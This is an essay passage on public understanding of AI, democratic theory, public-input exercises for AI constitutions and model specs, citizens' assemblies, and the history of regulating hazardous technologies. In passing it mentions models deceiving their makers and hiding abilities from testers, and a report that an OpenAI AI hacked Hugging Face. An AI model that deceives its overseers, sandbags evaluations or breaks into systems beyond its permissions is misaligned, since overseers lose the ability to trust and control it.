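Most Americans know what chatbots do, but most don't know how they work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults, in which 86 per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 28 per cent knew that a chatbot answers a question by guessing which words should come next. The most common answer, chosen by 45 per cent, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent correct. About half of all respondents knew that chatbots can make things up.

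Battiston and his colleagues asked people to choose among three descriptions of how language models work and paid them for correct answers. Only 24 per cent chose the correct one, prediction, which is fewer than the third expected from random guessing. Yet in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45 per cent of Americans felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI.

Voters can recognise a serious warning without knowing all this, but some of these mistakes bear directly on the danger. When a model deceives its makers, nobody has written a rule telling it to, which is much of what worries alignment researchers. But a third of the people in Mishra's data thought programmers wrote down rules for how a chatbot should write, and anyone who believes this will naturally assume that somebody can find the bad rule and delete it.

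Many people may therefore have a reasonable fear that they got from an unreliable source. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the *Terminator* films, in which robots turn on humanity. An industry spokesman can easily mock a fear that comes from a film, and the person who holds it may not know how to answer.

### When a majority is wiser than its members

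A group can be much more reliable than its members, so individual ignorance doesn't settle whether the public is a good guide. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785. Suppose three voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. This advantage grows quickly as the group gets larger, but if each voter is slightly worse than a coin toss, the majority does worse than a single voter, and that gap also grows quickly.

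| Chance that each voter is right | Chance that a majority of 101 voters is right | Chance that a majority of 1,001 voters is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 84% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | about 16% | under 0.1% |

These figures illustrate Condorcet's jury theorem and hold only if voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But real voters read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians. Imagine that 201 of the 1,001 voters repeat the opinion of one television presenter, who is also right 55 per cent of the time. When the presenter is wrong, about 440 of the other 800 still vote correctly, but a majority needs 501. So the majority is right only when the presenter is, and its reliability falls from over 99.9 per cent to 55 per cent. If just 101 voters copy him, it falls to about 71 per cent.

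Copying can also make a confused public more accurate. If people would each be right 45 per cent of the time on their own, but 201 of them follow a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, their majority will also be right about 90 per cent of the time. Much depends on whom people copy, which is why the earlier point about independent experts matters. AI adds another risk. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of American adults use ChatGPT. If many of them asked it how strictly to regulate AI companies, they would all be consulting a product of one of those companies.

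The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a certain model could help an amateur make a virus is such a question, and the public may well be on the bottom row of the table for technical points like this. The question of how much danger to accept for faster medical research has no correct answer, at least none that would let someone mark the voters right or wrong, so the case for asking the public about it rests on legitimacy.

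### Caplan, Brennan and Landemore

Some defenders of democracy argue that uninformed votes cancel out. Suppose 900 of 1,001 voters know nothing and toss a coin, while the other 101 know the answer. The coin-tossers split about evenly, so the informed minority decides the vote and the majority is right over 99.9 per cent of the time.

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that uninformed voters lean in the same wrong direction rather than erring at random. If the 900 vote wrongly 60 per cent of the time, the informed minority almost always loses. Caplan compared economists' and the general public's answers to the same questions in a 1996 survey, and the differences remained after he allowed for income and job security. He thought voters had little reason to correct themselves, because a single vote almost never decides an election.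 A voter can therefore keep a comforting false belief without suffering for it, whereas a shopper who believes something false about a car bears the consequences.

One of the errors Caplan identified was that people tend to see saved labour as lost jobs rather than progress. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and Caplan's argument gives a reason, though not a conclusive one, to discount that expectation. Economists are confident because earlier machines replaced some tasks and left people others to move to, but a machine that could do nearly all mental work might not leave them others. Caplan's method also needs experts who are reliable enough to judge the public's answers, and experts disagree about AI.

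The philosopher Jason Brennan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compared an ignorant electorate to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. Brennan argued that citizens who must live under the choices of careless voters can fairly object, just as the defendant could. He was willing to consider giving more votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

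The comparison with a jury is powerful, because voters do impose risks on each other. But somebody has to write the test, and whoever holds power would want to write it. A test about AI would also favour the people who build it, who would score very well and have more money at stake than anyone else. Brennan's argument is more persuasive as a reason to keep technical details off the ballot than to take votes from people.

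Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, makes the opposite case in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She accepts that ordinary people know less than experts, but argues that a large and varied group can still make better decisions than a small group of the cleverest people, because clever people with similar training tend to miss the same things. Among other examples, she uses the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors gradually find the flaws in a murder case. Two of them, neither an expert, each supply something the others lack. One grew up in a slum and knows how people hold a switchblade. The other notices marks on a witness's nose and realises that she wears glasses.

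Her argument relies partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse problem-solvers beat a team of the best individual ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed whether the model shows this. The film's jurors also have an advantage over voters because they sit in one room until they agree. Most voters never discuss AI policy with anyone who disagrees with them, and organised discussion is meant to give them the chance.

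Landemore's argument, like the practical case for consulting the public, works best for harms that people see for themselves. If the question is whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers, no juror has the missing fact. But even on that question, her warning about similar training applies to the engineers, who mostly know each other and share an interest in continuing the work.

### Educated publics that went wrong

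Well-informed people can lack decency. In 1933 Germany had some of the world's best universities, and its scientists had won more Nobel prizes than any other country's. Nazi students had taken control of the national student union two years earlier. Doctors joined the Nazi party at a higher rate than most other professionals. In January 1942 fifteen officials met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and eight of them held doctorates.

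Germany's educated public never gave the Nazis a majority in a free national election. Their best result was about 37 per cent, in July 1932, and their share fell that November. Hitler became chancellor because conservative politicians, thinking they could control him, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. Germany's history is therefore at least as strong a reason to distrust a well-educated elite as to distrust voters.

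Radio and schools also shaped public opinion in Germany. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that access to radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled broadcasts. The Nazis took control of broadcasts within weeks of Hitler's appointment, and access to radio then increased their vote. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans who grew up under Nazi schooling were still more antisemitic than other Germans half a century later.

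Compulsory sterilisation is a more uncomfortable example, because it happened in democracies with a free press. Starting with Indiana in 1907, more than 30 American states passed laws allowing it, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people, many of them poor and confined to institutions. University presidents, biologists and social reformers supported the policy as modern science. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, in a case about a young woman named Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", though Buck had done well at school. When Fortune magazine polled Americans ten years later, about two-thirds favoured sterilising "mental defectives".

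The public had taken its view from a respected source that was wrong. Much of the steadiest opposition came from Catholics, who had another authority to listen to. In 1931 the British Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill, which some Labour members opposed as an attack on working-class people. The bill's likely victims had representatives who could vote against it, whereas few of the Americans in institutions had anyone to speak for them. That is a good reason to want firm rights alongside majority rule, and to worry about how voters in one country will treat people in another who bear the risks of its AI.

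Education gives people some protection. In Mishra's data, graduates were more likely to know that chatbots invent facts, so they are presumably harder to fool with invented facts. Education protects people less from believing what they want to believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked what it meant. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, because their skill had made them better at finding reasons for what they already believed.

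Opinion on AI is not yet as tribal as opinion on guns. In Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. When Battiston and his colleagues tested people, optimists changed their views more after reading the gloomy statement than the hopeful one, and pessimists did the reverse. But party differences are already larger on some questions. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans.

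### Agreement on ends and on means

People can agree on an end, such as avoiding disaster, and still disagree about the means, such as a pause, compulsory audits or making companies pay for the harm they cause. Americans are unusually united on ends. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, though "guardrails" could mean almost anything.

Most people also agree on some fairly specific measures, especially testing by outsiders. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 89 per cent wanted companies to publish their safety tests, 89 per cent wanted independent review before release and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky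 system.

CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties favoured all five congressional proposals it covered, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation. This is a useful check, because it is easy to support a safety measure when nobody mentions the drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered, though the institute campaigns for such rules.

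People are much more divided over a pause. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Quinnipiac offered more choices. In its poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

Slowing AI development safely probably requires an agreement with China, but American voters are almost evenly split on international coordination. In Fox News's May poll, 51 per cent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Gallup found a majority for international cooperation in 2025, so some of the resistance may depend on how pollsters describe the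 alternative. Still, many Americans seem to want slower AI development but not the treaty it would probably require.

Americans also disagree about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, in which 28 per cent would have given the job to the tech industry, 26 per cent to state governments, 24 per cent to Congress and 11 per cent to the president. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the Pew survey that The Next Web describes, 67 per cent didn't trust the government to regulate it, and 59 per cent didn't trust the companies.

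In a July survey (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), Americans on average wanted 57 per cent of the focus of AI policy debates to be on science and 42 per cent on the public's values. That suggests a sensible division of labour, with voters choosing the goals and specialists working out how to reach them, although the two tasks are hard to separate. An official who decides how dangerous a model must be before the government blocks it is also deciding how much risk everyone else will live with.

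## Whether public values can be found out and put into AI rules

Most Americans want "guardrails" for AI, but engineers cannot build them and inspectors cannot enforce them until someone decides what they are. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and researchers have tried to get more usable answers from the public. Some have asked people to vote on rules for a chatbot, while others have brought small groups together to hear evidence and argue before deciding. Participants have mostly done the work well, but they have seldom had much power over what happened next.

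### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. In its 2023 method, a model wrote two answers to a question and then judged which better fitted a principle, such as honesty. Training on many of these judgments pushed the model towards the preferred kind of answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the unexplained choices of the paid workers companies had relied on before. The public could also write such a list.

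Anthropic's staff had compiled the original list of AI rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that Divya Siddarth co-founded, asked the public for another. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe recruiting 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

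Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on each other's short statements. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on repetition and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They then chose those with the widest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

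About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than bad. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model was more likely to decline.

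The public's principles therefore seem to have changed the model, though nobody could measure directly how well it followed them. Two years later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The effect on Anthropic's products was small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

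The organisers also had more influence than the vote count shows. They wrote 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, because pilot participants had been confused without any. They rejected the proposal that AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that a new constitution could not give a chatbot the ability to do so. That was reasonable in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report a crime today, and the public might want to vote on whether it should. Huang and colleagues published their data and listed their decisions, so others can at least check how much the framing mattered.

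### When majorities go in a circle

A chatbot can be both honest and friendly, so people can vote on each of those principles separately. Policies often compete with each other, and a majority vote among them may produce no winner. Suppose 90 people have to choose between pausing AI development, requiring audits of AI companies, and making the companies liable for any harm they cause. The 90 people belong to three groups of 30, with these preferences:

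| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fear a catastrophe | Pause | Audits | Liability |
| People who want progress with checks | Audits | Liability | Pause |
| People who distrust inspectors | Liability | Pause | Audits |

A pause beats audits in a vote by 60 to 30, because the people who fear a catastrophe and the people who distrust inspectors both prefer it. Audits beat liability by the same margin, because only those who distrust inspectors prefer liability. But liability also beats a pause by 60 to 30. So whichever policy the 90 people adopt, 60 of them would prefer the same alternative.

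Whoever runs the meeting can then choose the result by choosing the order of the votes, even if everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. If the first vote is between audits and liability, and the second is between the winner and the pause, the pause wins. If the first vote is between the pause and audits, liability wins in the end. If it is between liability and the pause, audits win.

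A better voting system cannot remove the problem altogether. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He set two modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too, and the group's order for any two options should not depend on how people rank a third. He proved that the only rule that always meets both is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking decides everything.

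The organisers of the 2023 exercise measured something different, which was how acceptable each statement was across groups. A program sorted the participants into two groups according to how similarly they had voted. For each statement, the organisers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares together:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

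Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. If 90 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B agree with a statement, it has 73 per cent support overall but scores 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). If 70 per cent of each group agree with another statement, it has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). In the exercise, a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which it could reach with 85 per cent support in each group.

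*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process was still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if the program has identified it as a group, and the program identifies groups only by their votes. If disabled people made up a tenth of both groups and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and become a rule. A formula like this is therefore no substitute for firm legal rights. Huang and colleagues also could not balance their sample by race, because they depended on the survey company's demographic data.

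The method also gives no way to choose among the three policies in the example. If 90 per cent of each group find their first choice acceptable, 80 per cent their second and 10 per cent their third, each policy scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.07. A rule that companies must publish their safety tests might score far higher, at about 0.73, if 90 per cent of each group supported it. Searching for agreement is a good way to find measures that a government could adopt quickly, but it does not resolve the dispute over a pause.

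Agreement on separate principles can also hide disputes. People who want a chatbot to be helpful and people who want it to be harmless can accept both principles and still disagree about how it should answer a question on how poisons work. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, and acknowledged that in practice the choices would need much more human input.

### OpenAI's surveys and its Model Spec

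OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In 2023 the company gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting such rules. One team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider in difficult conversations, such as when someone wants advice about an abortion. Participants explained the values behind their answers and judged which values were wiser in that situation. Eighty-nine per cent thought the final result was fair, even if other people's values ranked above their own. OpenAI set up its own team to continue this work.

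OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer was a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

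The 80 per cent agreement is probably less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model's rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because the Spec agreed with them. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and noted that a different ranking model might have applied the Spec differently.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes relying mostly on an AI model. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

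Some of this caution was justified, because participants judged answers one at a time. A person who likes a persuasive political message may not have considered what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of them. But a company that can reject advice for good reasons can also reject it because following it would be expensive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason applied.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people could "access, understand, and help shape". On 29 October it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits on how developers and users can direct its models. According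 to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI invited the public to comment on the values and the trade-offs between them. Neither account mentions an organised exercise like the one in 2025, so there is little sign that the public had a structured part in writing the new Spec.

The five values often conflict, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, so the document is really about trade-offs. Few people would object to any of the values, so a survey that asked whether AI should be honest and caring would be nearly useless. OpenAI would learn more by asking when a model should refuse a user's request that might harm someone else.

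The public can help choose a model's rules, but even perfect rules have no effect unless engineers can get the model to follow them. OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the update followed closer scrutiny of the company after its AI hacked Hugging Face.

### Who gets asked

Anthropic also published a new constitution in 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. A Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」の新たな“憲法”を公開* (2026), says Anthropic will keep revising the document using expert opinion.

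In a separate and much larger consultation, Anthropic invited Claude users in December 2025 to talk to a version of Claude that asked questions and adapted them to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers respondents in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*, a Russian report of the results, 27 per cent mentioned unreliable AI as a concern, 22 per cent jobs and the economy, and 22 per cent losing their independence or ability to make decisions. Eighty-one per cent said AI had already helped them at least partly towards what they wanted from it.

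These interviews are a rich source of hopes and fears, but like other surveys of volunteers, they cannot show what the public thinks, and they left out people who avoid AI. Another limitation is that Anthropic asked people about their hopes and experiences rather than asking them to choose a rule.

The other exercises had narrower samples. Huang and colleagues asked only Americans, and said that people elsewhere might well choose different principles. OpenAI required its participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Leaving people out can change the results. In Anthropic's interviews, people in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as Europeans and Americans to say that nothing about AI worried them. Many saw AI as a way to get around a shortage of teachers or capital. A rule that made AI safer but more expensive might seem unfair to people in Kenya,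 even if Californians considered it cautious.

None of the public-input exercises whose results were used in models covered whether anyone should build more powerful ones. Lazar and colleagues wanted that question to come first, but a company whose business depends on the answer is badly placed to ask it.

### Assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, except that organisers ask participants the same questions before and after the discussion to see how their views change. In one held near Dallas in 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing politics, and the share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

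Many people answer polls about AI without knowing much about it. A citizens' assembly can show what people would think if they had time, briefings and someone to argue with. But its members then stop being typical of the public. Voters who have not heard the evidence may see no reason to accept a conclusion they would not have reached themselves.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries concluded that chatbots could behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that this programme, which began while he was at Meta, has become a joint effort by several companies. He also points to newer panels in Utah and in Snohomish, Washington.

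The best example of an assembly followed by a law is in Taiwan. In 2024 its digital ministry wanted to stop fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in small groups and favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for victims' losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both ideas. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly probably did more to shape the law than to cause it, though most assemblies achieve less.

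Supporters make larger claims for Taiwan. Rose cites its former digital minister, Audrey Tang, who credits reforms including new digital tools with raising citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. The tools may have helped, but Taiwan also elected a new government in those years and handled the start of the COVID pandemic unusually well. Observers disagree about Taiwan's wider record. RAND's reading list *Enhancing Democracy with AI* includes both a favourable account and an article that calls the experiment "a huge flop".

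The European Union's recent panel on democratic resilience was more typical. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. AI was one of many topics, along with social media, education, inequality and preparing for crises. According to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, a Romanian report, the panel wanted people to have reliable information and be able to recognise manipulation, and wanted the risks of new technology to be managed properly. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. Whether they had would be hard to check, since a government could claim to be managing risks properly whatever it did.

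A precise recommendation can fail too. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without a filter". The 150 members produced 149 proposals, and the government rejected some and weakened many others. In 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of about 3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion could also only advise, but it had more effect. Its 99 members favoured legalisation in 2017, a parliamentary committee took up their conclusions, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum the next year. The Irish assembly's advice went to people who could make the change, and politicians had to answer it in public.

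### Discussion with help from AI

Assemblies are small because good discussion takes a lot of time and skilled staff. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do some of that work, using a system they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair public reasoning can lead people to agree.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model used the opinions to draft several statements for the group. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen draft, and the system used their comments to improve it.

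The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The system also took account of dissenters' criticisms when it revised a statement, so the result did not simply reflect the majority's view. But the system's lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

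A draft that everyone can accept should not be treated as a decision, because people might endorse the statement "AI companies should be accountable for serious harm" while disagreeing about every law that would achieve it. Who writes the draft also matters. An AI company's model might summarise opinions on the voting age well and still, without anyone intending it, soften a group's demands for regulating AI companies. Organisers could reduce this risk by using several models from different sources and letting people see which opinions each draft left out.

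Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a later test with a real council. The British think tank and its partners are spending €1 million on trials of technology for public discussion. In Camden, London, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Organisers then randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the local population and take part in three online sessions. They planned to put the group's ideas to other residents, then bring the responses back to the 41 for final conclusions.

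Participants liked the sessions, though several wished they could have seen each other during the audio-only parts. Demos concluded that people need to see one another to form the relationships that good discussion depends on. That suggests a limit on how far technology can enlarge an assembly, because software can collect opinions from 80,000 people but they cannot all get to know each other. Alternating between a small group and a large one, as in Camden, seems a sensible compromise because outsiders can reject the small group's proposals.

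### Giving the public a decision

A company gives up little by inviting public input that it can ignore. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) makes this complaint about an OpenAI policy paper that proposed auditing, incident reporting and "mechanisms for public input". He calls the paper marketing and recalls that OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill containing similar safety measures. OpenAI may have had honest objections to the bill's details, but his criticism still suggests that a useful test is whether a company supports public control when the public could overrule it.

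In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a way to give the public such power in the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after three months of briefings on AI. It would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up so much business. He also thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

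The council would choose among constitutions written by others. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would assess the candidates for risks and gaps. This would spare the council a technical job it had no training for, but the organiser would keep much of its power. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefings, and companies could submit several versions of what they already wanted to do. The council would be more independent if it could call its own witnesses and reject every candidate.

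Choosing three constitutions would also make disagreement easier to handle. The three groups in the earlier example could not settle on one policy, but three groups that want different chatbots can each have one. OpenAI has raised the similar possibility of several default settings that reflect different values. This works for a chatbot's manners or its approach to political questions, but not for a pause or a rule against helping people make viruses, because one model without the rule puts everybody at risk. A society needs a single answer on those questions, and a random group of 100 Americans would have a weak claim to decide for the whole country, let alone the rest of the world. An assembly could still publish a recommendation, as Ireland's did, and leave the decision to elected legislators or a referendum.

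## How societies responded to earlier dangerous technologies

Even when the public's wishes are clear, somebody still has to pass a rule that works, and people look to history to judge how likely that is. In *America Needs Better AI Ambitions*, Prabhakar and Ramzanali (2025) write that the United States has an unparalleled record of advancing new technologies while managing their downsides. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which covers fourteen hazards including asbestos and radiation, gives a much bleaker account, with many examples of governments ignoring early warnings and even "loud and late" ones.

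The table below gives the response lag for the cases people cite most often.

| Case | First credible warning | Visible event | First binding rule | In effect | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (US) | 1960 | Children with missing limbs, 1961–62 | Drug law, 1962 | 1962 | About 2 years |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973 | None | Conditions on federal grants, 1976 | 1976 | 3 years |
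| CFCs in spray cans (US) | 1974 | None | Ban, 1978 | 1978 | 4 years |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1947 | None | Licensing law, 1954 | 1954 | 7 years, before any commercial plant |
| Fallout from nuclear tests | 1954 | Poisoned fishing crew, 1954 | Test ban treaty, 1963 | 1963 | 9 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | 1970 | 25 years |
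| Climate change | 1979 | No single event | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2005 | 26 years, with little effect |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | Deaths of workers, 1924 | Lead-free petrol rule, 1973 | 1974 | 52 years |
| Pandemic preparation | 2003 | SARS, 2003 | International health rules, 2005 | 2007 | 4 years on paper, but most countries were unready in 2020 |

Some of these figures depend on judgement. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, date the first credible warning about carbon dioxide to 1897, which would make the lag 108 years. The table instead starts from 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. The lag also depends on which rule is counted. The United States regulated CFCs in spray cans within four years, but worldwide limits took fifteen.

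### Three quick responses

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It damaged more than 10,000 children, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. One of her reasons was a British doctor's letter, published in December 1960, about nerve damage in his patients.

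Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but by mid-1962 his opponents had greatly weakened his bill. In July the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The public outcry led both houses of Congress to pass a strong version of the bill unanimously, and it became law in October. Congress was able to act so quickly partly because Kefauver had already introduced a bill.

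*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that thalidomide led to a requirement that companies prove their drugs are effective. That requirement didn't fit the disaster perfectly, because thalidomide was an effective sedative and its problem was safety. Kelsey had blocked it under an older law, which Congress passed after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. West Germany, which had the most victims, had no full system for approving drugs before sale until 1978.

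Scientists moved quickly to address the risks of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1973, some feared that modified bacteria might spread cancer. The next year, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments, and they did. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health made these precautions a condition of its grants in 1976.

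The public had little say in the pause on recombinant DNA research but became more involved afterward. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of residents spent months hearing evidence, much as a citizens' assembly would, and recommended letting the work continue under stricter conditions. The city made those conditions law in 1977.

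Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, attributes the broad compliance partly to an understanding that the pause was temporary. It probably also helped that the danger turned out to be small. Nobody fell ill, and officials soon relaxed the rules. Scientists later had much more trouble agreeing on limits for editing human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

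The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They also called for a boycott. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the effects of both the boycott and the later treaty. American shoppers bought fewer aerosols before any national rule existed, since roll-on deodorant worked just as well. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the United States and Sweden then banned most CFC aerosols, while the European Economic Community agreed only to stop increasing production of the main CFCs and to use less of them in aerosols.

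Progress on limiting CFCs stalled in the United States under President Reagan. Craig, writing for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, recalls a cabinet official who suggested that Americans simply wear hats and sunscreen. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits the following year. The Open University points out that governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before anyone had linked the hole to CFCs, and without a definite case of harm to a person.

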